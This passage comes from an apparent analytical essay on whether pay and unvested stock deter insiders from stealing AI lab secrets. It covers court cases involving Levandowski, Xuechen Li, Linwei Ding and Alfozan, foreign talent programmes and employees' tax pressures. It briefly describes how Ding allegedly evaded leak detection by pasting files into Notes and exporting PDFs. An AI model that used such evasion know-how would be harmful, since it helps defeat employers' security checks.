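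Levandowski resembles the founder in the earlier example more than he does the salaried recruit. In his plea agreement, he accepted that the document he took could have cost Google up to $1.5 million, far less than his bonus. But he and Otto's other founders stood to gain from a sale worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The final value of that sale depended on technical progress, so anything that saved the team a few months could have been worth a lot to him.

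As part of its purchase of Otto, Uber also agreed to protect the founders against some of the legal claims that Google might bring. This would have made the possible penalties look smaller to Levandowski when he was deciding whether to do the deal. Uber later disputed that the promise covered the $179 million award.

### Xuechen Li, xAI and OpenAI

The closest case at a leading AI lab is that of Xuechen Li, who joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its model, Grok. The main account of what he did is xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which gives one side of a lawsuit.

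xAI alleges that it arranged the sale of more than $4.7 million of Li's shares in June 2025. Li then asked to sell more, and xAI helped him sell another $2.2 million because it wanted to keep him. He received the cash from this second sale on 25 July. According to xAI, on the same day he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal account, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

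On 1 August, his last day, Li signed a statement that he had returned all of xAI's information. Ten days later, the company found the copying during a routine review of its security logs. It alleges that Li then admitted the theft, with his lawyer present, in a handwritten note and in two meetings, but did not provide the password for the most important account. The company sued him on 28 August.

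The order of events in July affects how to read Li's motive. xAI says Li accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned on 28 July. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that OpenAI dates the offer itself to 28 July. Both companies could be right if he accepted and resigned on the same day. If so, and if xAI is right about the copying, Li took the files while he was still negotiating, before he had a formal offer.

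Li has not given his own full account in public. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room, and Li learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. His lawyers argued that answering xAI's questions about where he had stored its data could help prosecutors convict him. He therefore invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Invoking this right is not an admission of guilt. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions.

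In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li on 2 September from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. His lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue such an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there.

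Li therefore lost a job at one of the world's best-paying companies within weeks, before any court had decided whether he stole anything. At OpenAI's average rate for 2025, four years of stock awards would have been worth about $6 million. He lost this because a judge and his new employer both acted quickly, and the loss had nothing to do with his unvested xAI stock.

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging a group of employees to bring secrets with them. It accused Li and a second engineer of copying source code. OpenAI replied that it had never asked Li to download anything or received any of the code, and that the second engineer, by xAI's own account, had deleted his copy before leaving xAI. It said xAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate employees who wanted to leave. xAI also cited a link that an OpenAI recruiter had sent Li the day before the alleged copying.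 OpenAI said the link led to a page about pay and benefits, where Li could not upload files.

Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. xAI then argued that OpenAI had wanted to learn about Grok through Li's job interviews because ChatGPT was falling behind. Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking new hires about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

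This time Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint, and called continuing "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She ruled on whether xAI's allegations against OpenAI were enough to support a case, so she did not decide whether Li had copied the files. The Law Reporters still described Li as facing a separate matter at that time, and xAI's claims against him had not gone to trial.

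The ruling shows that legal risk can fall unevenly on an employee and the company that hires them. Under California law, a company is not liable merely because a new employee has a competitor's secrets or seems likely to use them. The old employer has to show that the company itself obtained, disclosed or used them. Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI protected its code by keeping Li out of OpenAI, but that this also made it harder to argue that OpenAI had used the code.

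Proving use would be difficult even if the recruit had started work. A competitor that calls customers on a stolen list reveals that it is using the list, but people outside a lab can't easily tell whether a stolen training method improved its model. Fast progress can sometimes serve as evidence instead. Beck Reed Riden describes a dispute between two self-driving car companies in which an expert testified that the defendant could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks since a key employee had left the other company. Fast progress is weaker evidence of theft at AI labs, which often release improved models within months of each other.

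### Apple's accusations about job interviews

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns the period before a candidate gets the job. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, which is developing its own devices. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI attracted them with the chance to build a successor to the iPhone and with salaries and stock options that Apple did not match.

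Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates who still worked at Apple to study confidential material before their interviews, and asked them to bring "actual parts", prototypes and design material to "show and tell" sessions. The parts allegedly included batteries and main circuit boards, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, of using Apple's internal project names when he interviewed its staff. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and was a vice president of product design. Apple also accuses a second former employee of taking dozens of files.

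OpenAI responded that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Lawyers who spoke to IAM for *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (2026) expect OpenAI to argue that any employee who took files acted alone, that it designed its own prototypes independently, and that the interviews covered only general engineering skills. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff is legal in California, but that if former employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

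If Apple's account is correct, OpenAI's pay offers would have had a different effect from the offer to Li. Lin found that xAI had described only ordinary questions about past work, while Apple alleges specific requests for physical parts. A candidate who received such a request might reasonably think they would lose the job if they refused. A larger offer would give them more to lose, and so increase the temptation to comply.

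The candidates would also have had less reason to fear the new employer's reaction, because they would have been doing what it asked. The remaining risk would be that Apple found out, but an interview may involve no copying of files, and Apple's security software can't record what someone says or carries in a bag.

These claims are unproven and concern consumer hardware, not AI models. But another recent case suggests that courts take secrets obtained through hiring seriously. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in California granted an injunction in a dispute between two companies that supply data services to AI developers. The plaintiff alleged that its competitor had obtained confidential information while interviewing and then hiring one of the plaintiff's employees. The injunction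 protects the information while the case continues but does not settle who is right.

### Does wealth protect against this kind of theft?

Levandowski's conviction shows that someone with a fortune may still take files to a new venture. If xAI's allegations are true, Li did the same on the day he received the last of about $7 million. Both men already had most or all of the money, and their old employers could not take it back by dismissing them. This fits the Swedish lottery study, in which winning money did not make people less likely to commit crimes.

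Neither case is a good test of whether unvested stock deters theft. The public accounts don't give the value of any unvested stock Li held at xAI, and he had to give it up to join OpenAI anyway. A proper test would compare people who were about to leave with people who had a lot of unvested stock and no better offer. The CERT finding that thefts cluster around resignations would be expected if unvested stock deters theft until someone decides to leave, but also if people rarely want copies of their work until they are about to lose access to it.

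The cases that reach the courts are unrepresentative, because a company is more likely to sue if the employee was senior, the material was valuable and the competitor is one it wants to damage. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was already fighting OpenAI in other lawsuits. Companies may also mention a defendant's wealth for effect. The complaint against Li says he had "millions in cash on hand" when he betrayed xAI's trust. It would not have included that detail if he had owned no stock.

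Counting defendants is also an unreliable way to estimate how common theft is. Apple has sued two of the more than 400 people who moved to OpenAI, but it alleges that theft was much more widespread, and it may have missed other cases. Levandowski and Li were both caught partly through records of their downloads, which a researcher who memorised the same methods would not have left.

Like the records of spies, a list of wealthy thieves leaves out everyone who stayed honest, so it can't show whether wealth deterred others. The labs are better placed to find out because they have the download logs and pay records of everyone who leaves, but none appears to have published a comparison of the two.

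## Can a foreign state outbid an AI lab?

A foreign government could pay an insider more than any AI lab does, but the governments known to have bought secrets have rarely paid anything close to that. Some people who took secrets abroad, or tried to, were drawn less by cash than by a senior job, a research laboratory or capital for a company.

### What a state could afford

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

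| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
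| OC5 | Most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

RAND wrote these definitions to help labs plan their defences, not to estimate what anyone has spent on bribes. They still show that many attackers could not afford to outbid the labs. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, its staff's unvested units averaged about $16 million per employee, more than the whole budget of a standard state operation. An OC5 operation could replace that amount for about 60 people.

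A bribe can be smaller than what the insider stands to lose, because the insider might not get caught. Under the deterrence condition set out earlier, about $2.1 million could tempt someone with $16 million of forfeitable pay and $3 million of other penalties at stake if the chance of being caught is 10%. If the chance is 50%, it would take $19 million. A standard state operation could afford $2.1 million but not $19 million.

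A government can also offer refuge, which removes most of the risk of prison. But an insider who flees would certainly lose the $16 million, so the government would have to replace all of it and pay extra to compensate for a life in exile. Paying an insider to stay in the job and keep quiet is cheaper unless detection is likely.

Whether a government would want to spend that much depends on what the files are worth to it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty overview of attackers' motives, suggests that a thief might sell a leading model's weights to another country for $100 million or more, which is at least five times the size of a $19 million bribe.

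Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth so much, for three reasons. If models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind, the buyer gains only a short lead. Buyers also couldn't make much money by selling access to the model, because a company like OpenAI has more chips and can serve customers more cheaply. And the weights reveal the model's structure but little about how the lab trained it, so they don't help much in building the next one.

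The price depends heavily on the length of the lead. If a six-month lead were worth $100 million and the value rose in proportion to time, a two-month lead would be worth about $33 million. China is probably the richest potential buyer, but it already has a fairly good substitute for a stolen model, because the best downloadable models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones.

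An unreleased model could be worth much more. Banerjee gives the example of a model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a lagging country could use to catch up. But the employees with access to such a model may be among those with the most stock to lose.

These values are much lower than the estimate from Gekker and colleagues, who describe a leading model's weights as "potentially worth billions". The estimates are compatible because a lab has the customers, chips and engineers to profit from a model, and a thief may have none of them. Even at the lower values, a determined state could afford a bribe larger than most employees' pay packages.

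### Why known payments are so much smaller

Only four of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study are known to have made $1 million or more. Payments have also been modest in more recent cases involving technology companies.

Ahmad Abouammo, an American who worked for Twitter, passed private information about users to Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The judge ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the money and luxury watch he had received.

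Peter Williams sold secrets that were more like an AI lab's. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says that Williams, an Australian, stole eight "zero-day exploits" from an American defence contractor between 2022 and 2025. These are techniques for breaking into software through flaws that nobody has yet fixed. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Williams was a senior manager at the contractor and presumably well paid. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for the exploits, and his employer estimated its losses at $35 million.

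One reason for such low prices is that a buyer only has to offer what the seller will accept. Thomas Cavanagh, the Northrop engineer, asked for only $25,000 for secrets that were worth far more to the Soviet Union. Few insiders can seek competing offers, because each extra buyer they approach could be an undercover agent. A researcher with $16 million at stake would probably demand much more than Cavanagh did, so a state may have to pay far more at an AI lab than in past cases.

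The two sides also have little reason to trust each other. An insider can't prove that stolen files are genuine without handing some over, and can't sue a buyer who then refuses to pay. The buyer may fear a fraud or a trap. Both can reduce the risk by starting with a small payment for a small delivery. But after that first exchange the insider has committed a serious crime, and the buyer can threaten to reveal it instead of paying more.

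A state can also get what it wants by hacking the lab, placing its own people there or hiring former employees. If hacking would cost $5 million and work just as well, no sensible intelligence service would pay an insider $19 million. Better computer security could therefore raise the bribes that insiders are offered, because it makes hacking more expensive.

The known cases may also understate what governments pay, because the best-paid thieves could be the ones nobody has caught, especially if they can hold cryptocurrency abroad.

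Governments sometimes pay more when they know what they are getting. In 2000, the FBI reportedly paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for the file that exposed Robert Hanssen as the spy the bureau had spent years looking for. A foreign state might therefore pay at least as much for the right model.

### What recruiters have offered scientists and engineers

Foreign governments can also compete openly for AI researchers by offering them jobs. China has done this through talent programmes, which give scientists and engineers money and other benefits to work there. In *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2019), a US Senate subcommittee counted about 200 such programmes. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017.

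Joining a talent programme is not theft, and many countries try to attract scientists or bring their own back. The subcommittee was concerned that some contracts required participants to hide their Chinese appointment from their American employer or gave the Chinese institution rights to their work. It described one participant who took more than 30,000 files from a US government laboratory before leaving for China.

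The standard Thousand Talents bonus was 1 million yuan, or about $150,000, and researchers could get several times that in funding for their work. In August 2023, Reuters reported that China had quietly replaced much of the plan with a programme called Qiming, which recruits in sensitive fields such as computer chips. Typical signing bonuses were 3 million to 5 million yuan, or $420,000 to $700,000, and recruits could also get help buying a home.

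Some individual contracts offered more. Prosecutors said that Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month. It also promised about $158,000 a year for living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. A jury convicted Lieber in 2021 of tax offences and of lying to the US government about his role, but nobody accused him of stealing secrets.

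Chip companies have recruited in a similar way. In 2020, Nikkei Asia reported that two Chinese chip projects had together hired more than 100 engineers and managers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. One, a Wuhan company called HSMC, offered some people 2 to 2.5 times their total yearly pay. Nikkei Asia did not accuse these recruits of theft.

HSMC ran out of money before it produced any chips, and it dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021. Chiang Shang-yi, a former TSMC executive who had run the company, later called his time there a nightmare. A recruit who gives up their prospects at an established company for a large offer abroad may never receive the full amount, and might find it hard to enforce the contract in a foreign court.

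In a South Korean case, prosecutors do allege theft. In October 2025, they charged a former Samsung researcher, identified only as Jeon, in Seoul over the transfer of memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They said CXMT paid him about 2.9 billion won ($2 million) over six years, including a signing bonus and stock options. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won developing the technology, more than 500 times as much. Prosecutors also said someone had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which would not show up in download records.

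OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year gives an idea of how these offers would look to someone at a leading lab.

| Payment or offer | Amount | Time to earn as much at OpenAI's average stock pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thousand Talents standard bonus | $150,000 | 5 weeks |
| Saudi payments to Abouammo | $242,000 | 8 weeks |
| Qiming signing bonus | $420,000–$700,000 | 3–6 months |
| Lieber's contract salary for one year | Up to $600,000 | 5 months |
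| Operation Zero's payments to Williams | $1.3 million | 10 months |
| CXMT's pay to Jeon over six years | $2 million | 16 months |

None of these sums would attract the average OpenAI employee for financial reasons alone. But recruiters set them for professors, chip engineers and other people who earned less, and could raise them for AI researchers. If 100 OpenAI employees each earn $1.5 million in stock and a $200,000 salary a year, a government that offered them 2.5 times their current pay would spend $425 million a year. That is expensive, but a government that considers AI a national priority could easily afford it. Hiring them would also be legal in most cases, and they would bring what they had learned without having to copy any files.

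### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is the Google engineer mentioned at the start whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. He took files describing Google's specialised AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom card that connects them at high speed.

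According to the indictment described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He allegedly copied text into Apple's Notes application, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which got past Google's leak detection system.

Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. According to the indictment, the job came with a salary of 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a yearly bonus and company stock. The salary was roughly $178,000 a year, while median total pay at Google's parent company was about $280,000 in 2022, so Rongshu was not outbidding Google in cash. The stock may have been the attraction, since potential investors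 were allegedly told that Ding owned 20% of the company.

By May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for training large AI models. That November he presented it to investors in Beijing. One company document mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China, he allegedly had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

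He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes his application, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He may have meant it, or he may have just written what an applicant for Chinese government money would be expected to write.

Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024.

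Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury in January 2026 that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

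In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because there was too little evidence of that intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven trade secret convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling.

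Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

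After Chhabria's ruling, Ding's case is better evidence of the appeal of founding a company than of Chinese state espionage, which it is often used to illustrate. Ding sought investors and government support, and prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of paying him for the files. He resembles the founder in the earlier example, for whom stolen work could raise the value of a large stake. More pay from Google would have given him more to lose, but it would have had to compete with both his hopes for Zhisuan and Rongshu's salary.

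The US government has since acted against companies that might provide such opportunities. In October 2026 it sanctioned the Chinese venture capital firm MiraclePlus, three entities linked to MiraclePlus, and Zhisuan, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The threat of sanctions could reduce the rewards of theft, which a lab's pay policy can't do, if it makes investors more careful about founders who arrive with a former employer's files.

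### Abdulrahman Alfozan

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, with secretly recording conversations at the company. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the charge.

The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

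Early reports noted that prosecutors had not alleged a motive or said that a foreign state had directed Alfozan. They later described links to Saudi Arabia in a memo arguing that he should stay in jail until his trial. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors wrote that Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also wrote that he had a one-way ticket there for parental leave, and that the Saudi government paid for his wife's flight after his arrest.

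The memo alleges that when the royal asked Alfozan when he planned to leave OpenAI, he replied that he would not go until his stock had vested. He had joined in July 2025, so most of a normal four-year grant would still have been unvested. His actual grant is not public, but if it were $6 million, the company's average stock pay, about $4.3 million would have remained unvested at the end of September 2026.

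If the memo is accurate, unvested stock delayed a job move that would have been legal. That doesn't show whether stock deters theft, because there is no proof that Alfozan was stealing secrets or that anyone offered to pay him for them. The exchange does suggest that using stock to retain people may have a drawback, since an employee who wants to leave but stays for the money keeps their access.

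Magistrate Judge Alex Tse initially ordered Alfozan held because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). His lawyer then asked for his release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, the lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating and that his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" made him likely to flee.

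Judge Tse agreed on 24 November to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Alfozan was to pay $500,000, and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

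Prosecutors asked the court the next day to return him to custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* also mentions a Saudi government offer of a "possibly limitless" amount of money. The money seems to have been offered towards his bail, not for OpenAI's secrets.

The trial is set for 20 January 2027, before the judge who heard Ding's case. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan faces one count with a maximum sentence of five years and has not been charged with espionage. A conviction on that count would not establish that he acted for Saudi Arabia or for money.

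### What states can offer besides cash

Lieber seems to have been interested in China partly for the recognition. After his arrest, he told FBI agents he had hoped to win a Nobel Prize. A government can offer a scientist a named chair, a large team or the leadership of a national programme. A lab can't match these by granting more stock, but it may be able to match them by giving a researcher more computing power or public credit. Leading AI labs already have much of the computing power and prestige that a foreign government would have to build up, which may protect them better than their pay does.

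A foreign state's offer of capital to start a company is easier to counter with money. A rich employee can fund a small start-up alone, and American investors compete to fund researchers who leave the top labs. A foreign government can still offer things that investors usually can't, such as a guaranteed customer, cheap land or protection from competitors. These matter most to founders who already want to do business in that country.

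Chenguang Gong, an engineer and citizen of both the United States and China, had also repeatedly sought money from Chinese talent programmes before he took more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, including designs for detecting missile launches. The Justice Department reports that he pleaded guilty to one count and received 46 months in prison, about four times Ding's sentence. Like Ding, Gong approached the programmes himself, so a lab that watches only for foreign recruiters contacting its staff could miss people like them.

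Help for an employee's family can be harder to refuse than money. A foreign government may be able to arrange medical treatment for a parent, a job for a spouse or permission for a relative to travel. Lab employees can pay for some of this themselves, but only the government can issue a relative's passport.

A government can also threaten relatives who live within its reach. According to American prosecutors, people working for China flew an elderly man to New Jersey in 2017 to tell his son that the family would suffer unless the son went home. The Chinese authorities wanted to prosecute the son and were not after technology, but the same method could work against an engineer. High pay does little to offset such threats, and an engineer who feared losing the job might be less willing to report a threat to the lab.

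Almost none of the recent spies in Herbig's study were coerced, but most of the people in the study were born in the United States and may have had few relatives a hostile government could threaten. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so more of their staff may be exposed to such threats.

### Why nationality is a poor guide to loyalty

Ding, Gong and Alfozan all have ties to the countries named in their cases, and Herbig found that divided loyalties had become more common among American spies. But distrusting employees from particular countries would not protect a lab. Williams, an Australian, sold his employer's secrets to a Russian broker, and Abouammo was an American who worked for Saudi Arabia.

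Theft is also so rare that nationality would be almost useless for finding thieves, even if the two were correlated. Suppose one in 10,000 employees from a particular country were thieves, which is more than ten times the rate Taylor and Snow estimated for people with access to classified information. A lab that suspected every employee from that country would be wrong about 9,999 people for every thief it found, and would overlook thieves from anywhere else.

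The US Justice Department faced similar criticism over the China Initiative, a programme it started in 2018 to fight economic espionage and other threats from China. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of stealing trade secrets or economic espionage. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions, and several of those cases collapsed. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, a year after his arrest.

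The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Such suspicion can also help foreign recruiters. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. In their results, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% said they had felt pressure to leave the United States. The respondents were not a random sample, and their answers may not apply to AI labs. But an engineer whose employer treats them as a likely spy has less reason to turn down an offer from abroad, even if the employer pays well.

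## Do unsellable shares or sudden cash-outs change loyalties?

Debt has pushed people into espionage, including Aldrich Ames. An AI lab employee may own millions of dollars of shares and still be unable to pay a tax bill or a deposit on a house, because the lab won't yet let anyone sell. Being able to sell ends the cash shortage, but it may also remove some of the employee's reasons to stay at the lab and follow its rules.

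### Rich on paper, short of cash

Suppose an employee earns $300,000 a year at a private lab and holds vested options on 50,000 shares. The exercise price is $4, and the shares are now worth $100 each. The employee pays $200,000 to exercise all the options and then owns $5 million of stock, but can't sell any of it until the lab holds a tender offer or goes public.

Many start-ups grant incentive stock options, on which employees normally owe no ordinary income tax until they sell the shares. But exercising the options can trigger the alternative minimum tax, a second calculation of income tax that applies when it gives a higher bill. It counts the employee's $4.8 million paper gain as income. Under the 2026 federal rules, a single person is taxed at 26% on the first $244,500 and 28% on the rest, for a total of about $1.42 million. The ordinary tax on the salary alone would have been about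 $68,000, so exercising the options adds about $1.35 million. If the employee lives in California, the state's own alternative minimum tax adds about $330,000.

The extra tax is about $1.7 million, or nine years of the employee's take-home pay of $187,000 a year. The employee may get some of it back as a credit in later years, but has to pay it first, by April of the following year.

An employee can avoid this bill by waiting until they can sell the shares, then exercising the options, selling the same day and paying the tax from the proceeds. Some people exercise before they can sell, in the hope of paying a lower tax rate on later gains. Others do so because they are leaving and many companies cancel vested options that a departing employee doesn't exercise within about three months. Someone who wants to quit a private lab may therefore have to find a large sum quickly or lose the options.

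RSUs usually cause less trouble. If they become shares only when the company lists or is sold, no tax is due until then, and the company can hold back some of the shares to cover it. But it may not hold back enough. Companies normally withhold federal tax at 22% on the first $1 million of such income in a year, while the top tax rate is 37%. If the employee in the example received $900,000 of shares from RSUs in one year, they would owe about $128,000 more in federal tax than the company had withheld.

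Kanchwala (2026), in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*, relays a *New York Times* report that many of Anthropic's staff put family homes and help for relatives ahead of luxury cars. Buying a $2.5 million house with a 20% deposit would require $500,000 in cash and a $2 million mortgage. At 6.5% interest, repayments would be about $152,000 a year, most of the take-home pay from a $300,000 salary.

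Some employees also want to give money away. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic matches employees' gifts of stock with its own shares, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities are already preparing to expand. An employee who has promised a fixed sum to one of them may find it hard to back out if the share price falls before then.

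Extra money may matter less to rich people, but those who plan to give it away could still want much more of it. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, but a second million dollars may buy a charity almost as much medicine as the first. Sam Bankman-Fried was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that promotes giving where it does the most good, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison for cryptocurrency fraud. People disagree about how sincere his charitable aims were, and one case can't show that donors are more likely to steal, but it does show that someone can publicly commit to giving and still be dishonest.

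Even so, theft is a poor way for most of these people to raise cash. The employee with the $1.7 million tax bill has stock worth $3.3 million more than the bill, and may be able to borrow, pay the tax in instalments or get the lab's permission for a private sale. A bribe big enough to cover the bill would also be hard to explain to the tax authority. The pressure is probably more dangerous when someone can't ask for help, for example because they are hiding gambling debts from their family.

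### When share prices fall

The tax bill in the example depends on the share price on the day the employee exercises the options, so it stays at $1.7 million even if the price later collapses.

| Later share price | Value of the shares | Value left after the tax bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $5 million | $3.3 million |
| $50 | $2.5 million | $800,000 |
| $30 | $1.5 million | −$200,000 |

After the dot-com crash of 2000, some technology workers owed more tax than their shares were worth. In 2008 Congress cancelled any of these tax bills that were still unpaid.

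Borrowing against the shares can make a fall in their price more dangerous. If the employee borrows $1.7 million to pay the tax, and the lender caps the loan at half the shares' value, a price drop of about a third would let the lender demand more collateral or repayment. Interest at 8% would also take $136,000 a year from the employee's pay. Lock-up agreements usually forbid employees from pledging their shares to a lender, so they may be unable to borrow this way when they most need to.

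AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5% on one day in early November and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that even before the sell-off that followed the US midterm elections, the AI chip company Cerebras had lost much of its value since listing six months earlier. This hurt employees who had held on to their shares.

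Anthropic listed two weeks after the sell-off. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The price had fallen 21% in two days, though it was still above the $83 listing price. Employees could not sell most of their stock because it was still under the lock-up.

A fall in the share price can both increase an employee's need for money and weaken the deterrent against theft. If the price halves, the unvested stock that an employee would forfeit by stealing is worth half as much, so a smaller payment could tempt them. Someone who expected $5 million and now has $2.5 million may also feel they have lost money, even if $2.5 million would have delighted them when they joined.

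### Financial advisers who lost money on their homes

Nobody has published a study of what AI lab employees do after losing money, but there is good evidence on American financial advisers. In *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct*, Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen (2021) used advisers' home addresses to follow changes in the value of their homes. They tracked the same advisers over time and compared them with colleagues who lived in the same ZIP code. Advisers committed more misconduct when their homes did badly.

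The comparison makes it unlikely that the cause was a firm pressing its staff to sell bad investments, which would affect all its advisers, or a local recession, which would affect the whole ZIP code. The link also appeared in misconduct against customers in other states, where house prices had moved differently. That makes it less likely that customers were complaining more because they had lost money on their own homes, even though their advisers had done nothing unusual.

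Some of the extra misconduct was deliberate. The working-paper version of *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* mentions churning, in which an adviser trades excessively in a customer's account to earn commissions. Churning is hard to explain as carelessness caused by stress.

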